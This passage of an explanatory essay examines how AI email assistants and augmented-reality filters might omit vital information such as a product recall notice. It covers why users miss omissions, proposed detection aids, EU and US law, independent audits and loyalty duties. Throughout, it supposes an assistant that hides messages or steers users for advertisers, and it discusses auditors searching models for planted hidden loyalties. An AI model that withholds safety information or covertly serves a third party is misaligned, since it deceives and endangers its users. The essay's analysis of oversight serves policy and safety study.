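These figures look worse given that 30% of participants reported an attack in the attack-free round, because the headset had misread their hand gestures. The rate of correct reports for the invisible box was not much higher than this false-alarm rate, and with only 20 participants, the difference could be chance.

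Many participants got past the invisible box without realising what it was. They walked up to the shapes and moved them by hand, but only one later mentioned doing so. Others blamed a slow connection or their own technique. The study takes its title from a student who noticed that a shape had moved, wrongly blamed their partner, and told them to stop doing everything.

The finding suggests that people recognise interference more easily when it produces a visible wrong result than when it only prevents something. An assistant that withholds a recall notice also produces no visible wrong result, although the blocked shapes weren't omissions, since everyone could see them.

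### Missing facts in text

The best comparison of omissions and factual errors in text comes from medicine. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages and edited them before "sending" them. The researchers had planted a serious error in four of the drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

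*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, found that 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty AI-generated drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

Fox and colleagues report that physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors. They contrast this with AI reviewers, which were particularly weak at catching omissions, but call the comparison "indicative only" because the tasks were so different. It also rests on just four drafts, so one unusually obvious or subtle error could have changed the result for its whole category.

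Unlike the user with the pressure cooker, the physicians could read the patient's original message next to the draft, and they were trained to know what a safe reply should contain. One draft didn't tell the parents of a child with a diabetic emergency to seek urgent care. A physician could notice that omission without any hint from the text, but only five of the 20 flagged the draft.

### Are people worse at noticing omissions?

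Research suggests that people usually underestimate how much information is missing. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often the cause would be something not listed. In one version, they left out several major causes. The estimates should have risen about sixfold to account for them, but only roughly doubled. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

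In other experiments, people readily learned a rule that depended on a symbol being present but struggled when the rule depended on the same symbol being absent. People also judge products confidently from descriptions that lack important details, a related tendency that consumer researchers such as Frank Kardes call omission neglect. This tendency is weaker when people decide what they need to know before reading the description.

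This may explain why the physicians did no worse on omissions. Someone who already knows what a reply should contain can check for each item, much as an AI reviewer does with the list-and-check method, while someone who reads only a summary has to imagine what else it might have said. So people are probably worse at noticing omissions when they see the result but not the source, which is the situation that matters most for a perception filter. On this evidence, they aren't necessarily worse when they have both the source and a clear idea of what belongs in the result.

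However, having the source in view isn't enough. One-sided AI summaries of search results shifted people's attitudes even though the half of the evidence that the summaries omitted was on the same page.

Expectations also explain which omissions a user would catch. If the assistant withheld a weekly message from the user's mother, the user would probably notice within a few days. The user would be less likely to catch the omission of a recall notice, which arrives once, without warning, from a company the user may not have thought about for years.

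### A button that shows everything

General warnings are the easiest aid to provide, but they don't seem to help much. Participants in the SwitchAR study missed the second switch after learning about the first manipulation, and the students who assembled the rocket had been expecting attacks. An aid that shows people what changed, or where to look, seems more promising.

Wang and colleagues propose a "reality verification mode" that turns off everything apps have drawn. Cheng and colleagues propose a similar escape to reality, which they compare to pressing control-alt-delete. Neither team tested its idea. Zhang and colleagues report that participants in the FocusAdapt study wanted control over what the software removed instead of a fully automatic system, but this preference doesn't show that people would use the control to catch a mistake.

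Research on change blindness suggests how such a button should work. A common laboratory method alternates two versions of a scene, showing each for about half a second, with a blank screen of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in between to hide the change. A headset that went dark for a moment when it switched to the unfiltered view would hide changes in the same way. An instant switch should make an erased sign seem to pop into existence, which is much easier to see. The headset's software could also outline the differences.

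The button's main weakness is that people have to press it. In the experiments above, hardly anyone would have been suspicious enough to do so. If the user checked the full inbox on about 1% of mornings, which is how rarely people open the sources cited in AI Overviews, the chance that they wouldn't check it on the morning of the recall would be about 99%.

The system could instead show the unfiltered view automatically before risky actions. Wang and colleagues suggest warning cues when someone reaches for an object or walks near a hazard, and 18 of their 26 participants supported using cues in some situations but not others. A headset could similarly turn off all virtual content for a second whenever the wearer reaches for a door handle. This would reveal an erased high-voltage sign even to a wearer who suspected nothing.

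### Counting what was hidden

An assistant could also give the user something visible to react to by stating how much it has left out, for example "34 messages withheld". Placeholders for missing lines helped AI models, but none of the user studies above tested a count.

Showing users only the total number of withheld messages would probably do little. If the assistant withholds between 25 and 45 messages on most mornings, no user could notice that the recall notice raised the total from 33 to 34. Totals by category would be more useful, because "1 safety notice withheld" is alarming. But an assistant that mistakes the notice for advertising would count it as a withheld advertisement.

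A list of senders avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement. The user could read 34 names in under a minute and might recognise the cooker's manufacturer. Doing the same in glasses would be harder. A faint outline around every erased object would show where something had been, but would bring back some of the clutter the wearer wanted to remove. A compromise would be to outline only things meant to be read, such as signs and labels.

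### Asking a second filter

A second filter from another company could process the same messages and alert the user when it disagreed with the first. Suppose each filter wrongly withholds one important message in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would withhold the same important message once in 10,000. But models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. If the second filter repeated a fifth of the first one's mistakes, both would withhold the same important message once in 500, which is still a fifth as often as one filter alone.

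Wang and colleagues propose something similar for headsets, in which software compares the displayed scene with a scan of the real room and alerts the wearer to unauthorised additions within seconds. Although they don't describe this use, the same comparison could also be used to look for real objects missing from the display, though the scan would need enough detail to include a flat sign on a flat door.

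No one has measured how either proposal affects users, and a second filter could make them less careful. Biro and colleagues suspected that physicians' attention faded because most of the drafts were fine, and four in 18 drafts in their experiment were wrong. A good pair of filters would make mistakes far less often, so its users would have even less practice at catching them and might dismiss the rare alert as another glitch.

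Researchers could test these aids with existing methods. Cheng and colleagues published the software for their experiment and suggest using it to evaluate defences. A study could erase a sign for half of its participants, give some of that half a button, a count or a second filter, and record how many asked about the sign. It would also need to record how often the other half wrongly reported that a sign was missing.

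## Laws, audits and legal duties

People rarely notice what a filter has left out, so a law that relies on their complaints will miss most omissions. As of December 2026, EU and US law banned some dishonest filtering and gave regulators some power to inspect the largest services. None of the main laws required an operator to show that its filter had passed on everything it should.

The recall notice falls into this gap. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer must contact every affected customer it can identify. The notice must be headed "Product safety recall", tell people to stop using the product immediately, and avoid words that play down the danger, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". These duties bind the companies that make and sell the cooker, but not the company whose assistant files the notice under advertising or cuts the instruction from a summary.

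| Law | Applies from | Filters it covers | Does it cover omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on manipulation | February 2, 2025 | All | Only deliberate ones that are likely to cause significant harm |
| EU AI Act: transparency | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for marking by older systems) | Chatbots, and systems that generate text, sound or pictures | Perhaps, if software erases an object from a picture |
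| EU AI Act: logs and security | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | "High-risk" systems, which probably excludes most assistants and glasses | Not directly |
| EU Digital Services Act | 2023 for the largest services, 2024 for others | Online platforms and large search engines, including AI Overviews, but not email | Only as a risk to assess |
| California's provenance laws | August 2, 2026, to January 1, 2028 | Image, video and audio generators, large platforms, and cameras, including those in glasses | No |
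| EU and US consumer law | Long in force | Most commercial filters | Yes, if the omission is misleading |

### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially influences people's behaviour and is significantly harmful, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, says virtual reality could make such manipulation easier because it gives more control over what people perceive. The European Commission's guidelines also list misdirection as a subliminal technique, according to Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act*.

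An operator that hid recall notices to please an advertiser could well break this rule. It would be deliberately deceiving users, who would keep using a cooker they would otherwise have put away and could be injured by the lid. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a news assistant that plays down criticism of an advertiser would rarely cause significant harm to any particular person. A model that misclassifies the notice as advertising isn't using a manipulative technique.

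The Act's rules on logs and security would be more useful to an investigator. Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically, though not in a tamper-evident log (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, AGORA's copy). Article 15 requires protection against attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and exam marking, and to safety components of certain regulated products.

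*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of these standards had come out by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline that its publisher keeps up to date.

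The amendments also make it harder to argue that a perception filter is high-risk. A system meant only for user assistance or convenience doesn't have a safety function, even inside a regulated product. The definition of a safety component still includes parts whose failure endangers people, so software that erases a high-voltage sign might qualify. But the high-risk rules would then apply only if the glasses also needed an outside safety assessment, and most consumer glasses probably don't.

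Article 50's transparency rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated or manipulated content in a form that software can detect. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a voluntary code on marking accompanies these duties. Systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output, but the other transparency duties were not delayed, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A picture from which software has removed a sign is arguably manipulated content, so it may need a mark. A filtered list of six genuine emails contains nothing to mark, and a label showing that AI wrote a summary doesn't show what the summary left out.

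The amendments allow the Commission's AI Office to enter business premises, copy data, appoint independent auditors, and order a company to provide access to an AI system and explain it. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Office is solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include Google's AI Inbox. National authorities may remain responsible for glasses, because AI related to regulated products is exempt from this rule. In either case, inspectors can only check compliance with the Act, which for an ordinary assistant mostly means the ban on manipulation and the transparency duties.

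### Ranking rules and provenance laws

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria by which they recommend content. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. A user can compare these with the personalised ones and perhaps find something that the operator hid from them in particular, but the comparison won't reveal an omission that affects everyone.

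Every year, these large services must assess the risks they create, including risks to public health and freedom of information. They must also pay for an annual independent audit and give approved researchers access to internal data about these risks. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union makes these assessments and audits the starting point for examining AI built into a large search engine, so AI Overviews fall under the rules. ChatGPT and other separate assistants are covered only if the Commission designates them, or part of them, as a large platform or search engine. Under the Act, neither email nor glasses are online platforms, although an app running on glasses could be part of one.

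In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing in its legal duty to give researchers access to public data.

The Act comes close to requiring services to report omissions. A hosting service that removes or demotes a post as illegal or against its terms must tell the person who posted it and give reasons, though this rule doesn't cover ordinary ranking. If email assistants had a similar duty, the cooker's manufacturer would learn that the notice had gone unseen and could send a letter, but spammers would get the same reports.

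California's provenance laws concern the origin of content. Since August 2, 2026, large providers of image, video and audio generators have had to put hidden disclosures in their output and offer a free tool for detecting them. From January 2027, large platforms must show users any available provenance data and may not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new recording devices must give buyers the option of including such data in their recordings. The definition of a recording device is broad enough to include glasses with cameras, but the requirement covers only recordings, not the wearer's live view. The rules for generators do not cover AI-written text, and none of these laws would help a user discover that a message is missing.

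Older consumer law deals with omission more directly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans leaving out important information if this is likely to change a consumer's "transactional decision", which includes a decision to keep or dispose of a product. It could therefore apply to someone who keeps a dangerous cooker because an assistant hid the recall. A court would still have to accept that the assistant's filtering was connected closely enough with selling or supplying a product. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can treat misleading omissions as deception. Both laws work well against a seller whose advertisement leaves out a defect, because anyone can read it. They are harder to enforce when an assistant hides something in one person's inbox, because somebody has to discover the omission before a regulator can act.

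### Who appoints the auditor?

An audit can find omissions that users can't see, but its value depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may examine and who decides what gets published.

Under the Digital Services Act, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the auditor can't sell the platform other services in the year before or after the audit, or charge a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. It publishes the audit report, but may remove confidential information. The auditor checks whether the platform met its legal duties. An auditor of Google Search could ask how Google assessed the risk of misleading AI Overviews, but doesn't have to search the model for a planted preference.

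In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. METR's staff are there by agreement, however, and not because the law requires it, as it does for bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

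METR's first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and separately said that the company's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. METR's report also did not address whether Claude steers its users.

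OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an agreement with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Some of the four specialise in models' hidden aims or inner workings, so they have skills suited to finding a planted loyalty, but whether they look for one depends on the scope. An assessor studying dangerous capabilities would have no reason to read OpenAI's advertising contracts or test how ChatGPT treats recall notices.

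An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law resembles California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The audits will presumably concentrate on the same kind of risk. But a filter that hid one company's product recalls could hurt many people one at a time without causing an incident of that size.

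An auditor looking for hidden steering would need access to the model and its training data, the standing instructions, the ranking software and a list of companies that pay the operator. Tests of behaviour alone have missed narrow loyalties that a search of the training data turned up. The auditor should be able to publish a finding of steering even if the details stay confidential. An operator could fairly redact a customer's emails or a security weakness, but not the name of a company whose product recalls it had hidden.

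### What regulators could demand soon

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated how ready 20 methods of overseeing AI in use were, drawing on the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Much existing law on frontier AI attaches to the computing power used to train a model, which says little about how an operator later uses it. Fifteen of the methods already have a commercial basis, though often not in a form that would satisfy a sceptical regulator. These six matter most for a filter:

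| What a regulator could require | Readiness | What it could show about the morning's mail |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of retrieved documents and citations | Available now | Which messages reached the model, if the log is honest |
| Signed tool calls | Available now from two of the four companies | That nobody altered the model's requests to other software |
| Reports of evaluations | Available now | How the assistant did in tests, according to the operator |
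| Attested inference | 2 to 3 years | Which model and software sorted the messages |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | 5 to 10 years | That this model produced this list from these messages |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 5 to 10 years | The same, without revealing the model's weights |

The methods available now are also the easiest for an operator to evade. Ansari doesn't rate retrieval logs fully adequate against any of the 12 types of adversary considered, because nobody outside the company can tell whether a log is complete. Current signatures on tool calls let a provider check its own model's output, but don't give outsiders independent proof of where it came from. Ansari's ratings are partly judgement. A second person re-rated seven methods and agreed with Ansari on five, but was more cautious about signed tool calls and about monitoring a model's written reasoning.

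Attested inference may be closer than the table suggests. Ansari attributes the delay to companies' product decisions rather than missing technology. Apple and Meta, which weren't among the four companies, already use attestation in consumer services. A regulator could reasonably start with large assistants that read private messages and require public software measurements and outside inspection of each release.

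Ansari's estimate that zero-knowledge proofs were orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use also looks cautious. Two months later, FlashProve made them cheap enough for random audits, though not for every email.

None of the 20 methods is designed to prove that a filter left nothing out. A regulator who wanted such evidence would have to require an independent record of what arrived, which raises a privacy problem. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. For email, the law could require the operator to give the user a complete, signed list of the messages that arrived and those that were withheld, and let the user decide whether an auditor may see it.

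### Rights over perception

Some researchers argue that people need new rights as well as better enforcement. A team led from the University of Glasgow, O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting People, Places & Media*, proposed several for a world in which many people wear augmented-reality glasses:

- **Perceptual autonomy** concerns who may change what a person perceives. It would give people control over their own view.
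- **Perceptual agency** concerns which parts of the world people may alter, such as another person's appearance or a shop's sign.
- **Perceptual integrity** concerns trust in what people perceive, and how to balance it against freedom of expression when augmented reality can spread false information.

These rights would cover omission. O'Hagan and colleagues imagine a sports fan who wears a virtual rainbow that other people's glasses can display. Another spectator could choose not to see it, or the authorities could block it for the whole stadium. They call such blocking "censorship by omission", and suggest that some virtual content might have to be visible to everyone. But that requirement would conflict with the other spectator's right to control their own view. A person who wants to erase all advertisements has the same conflict with an advertiser who has paid for a real billboard.

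O'Hagan and colleagues also consider the objection that existing rights are enough if courts interpret them properly. The European Convention on Human Rights already protects the freedom to receive information without interference by public authorities. That would help someone whose government blocked the rainbow, but it applies much less directly to a company that hides a recall notice. They also address the objection that technical limits on devices could prevent the harm. They reply that such limits often block useful applications too, and that engineers can't build in the right limits until society has decided what they should be. They leave this unsettled and offer their proposed rights as a starting point for debate rather than as draft law.

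In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) proposes narrower rules that would be easier to write into law. Rosenberg, an augmented-reality researcher, worries mainly about feedback loops in which an AI system tries to persuade someone, reads the reaction in their face, voice or pulse, changes its approach and tries again. Rosenberg would ban these loops, stop companies from keeping data on users' behaviour, limit emotional tracking and require virtual product placements to look different from real objects. An opinion piece by Rosenberg for VentureBeat adds that an assistant should have to announce when it starts promoting something for a third party.

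A complete ban on feedback loops would be hard to define, because a good tutor also watches for confusion and changes the explanation. The rule would have to depend on whose goal the system serves. Labels may not be enough either, since they made no clear difference to what people chose in the e-book experiment.

Most of these rules also deal with things a system adds. An assistant can hide a recall notice once, without reading anyone's emotions, which leaves no object to label. Rosenberg does discuss hiding, under the name "reality-masking", and gives the example of a city that replaces homeless encampments with virtual construction fences in people's glasses. The chapter calls for strict regulation of this but doesn't say how anyone would detect it.

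### Loyalty and choice

A duty of loyalty would require an operator to put its users' interests ahead of its own, much as a lawyer must do for a client or a trustee for a beneficiary. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed such a duty for companies that hold personal data in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). This duty would suit a perception filter better than a labelling rule would, because it would forbid the operator from protecting a business partner by keeping quiet about a danger.

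A fiduciary duty could also make steering easier to prove. Trustees generally have to avoid conflicts of interest, even if no one can show that a conflict changed a decision. A similar rule could forbid an email assistant's operator from taking money from companies whose messages the assistant sorts. An auditor could check this in contracts and accounts much more easily than they could find a bias in a model's billions of weights.

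In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious objection to a related proposal. A company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a business that depends on advertising may be unable to serve both them and its users faithfully. A strict duty might therefore rule out advertising-funded filters, while a weak one could give them an undeserved reputation for honesty. Loyalty is also hard to define when users' wishes conflict with their interests. Somebody who asks for fewer messages may still want a warning about their cooker. A loyal operator can also make honest mistakes, so the law would need a duty of care as well.

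Another proposal is to let people choose their filter. In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that large platforms open their feeds to "middleware", software from other companies that ranks and filters content for the user. Email already works roughly like this, since people can often connect another company's program to their mailbox. Middleware would be harder to add to glasses, because the maker controls the camera and the compositor, and an outside filter would need access to both. The Digital Services Act's option without profiling gives people much less choice, because the same company runs both versions.

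Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, pointed out in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021) that middleware needs a way to make money, and that it may have to process posts by a user's friends who never agreed to share them. The need for revenue is an especially awkward problem for a filter, because a competitor short of money may also turn to advertisers.

Choice also works badly when customers can't judge quality. An assistant that hides one recall notice a year will look better than one that shows them all if it keeps the inbox tidier, so competition alone may reward the wrong product. Published audits would help, as would letting a second filter read the same messages and report disagreements. Some people would still choose a filter that confirms their opinions. O'Hagan and colleagues imagine supporters of rival presidential candidates walking through the same city with different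 virtual layers that they chose themselves.

### When the state certifies filters

Few people can judge a filter themselves. A government agency could certify honest filters for them, but an agency that decides which filters people may use can also decide what those filters hide. China already requires security assessments and registration for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Its rules also require providers to uphold "core socialist values", which may be one reason why Chinese models refuse so many political questions. Democratic governments can also be tempted to influence what models say. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the government's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, though the order doesn't restrict what citizens may use.

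Technical guarantees offer little protection here. Ansari found none of the 20 methods adequate against a state that runs the AI system itself, and rated 17 inadequate. Attestation could even strengthen a censor's control. If phones accepted only filters on an official list, the censor could use the hardware to reliably confirm that everyone was running an approved filter, even one built to hide information from them.

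A safer law would let the state demand evidence but not approve content. It could require operators to publish their filtering policy, keep witnessed logs and admit auditors, but leave the choice of policy to users. Several independent bodies could issue certificates, and people could still run uncertified filters. Any government order to change what a filter shows could go into a public log, although a government could forbid this to keep the order secret.

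Even a rule that assistants must show signed notices from a product-safety regulator gives the state some influence over what people see. Such a rule is less dangerous than a power to hide messages, because the user can read the notice and disagree with it. But the law would need to limit the rule to a narrow purpose, such as recalls of products that the user owns, or a government could soon use the same channel for propaganda.
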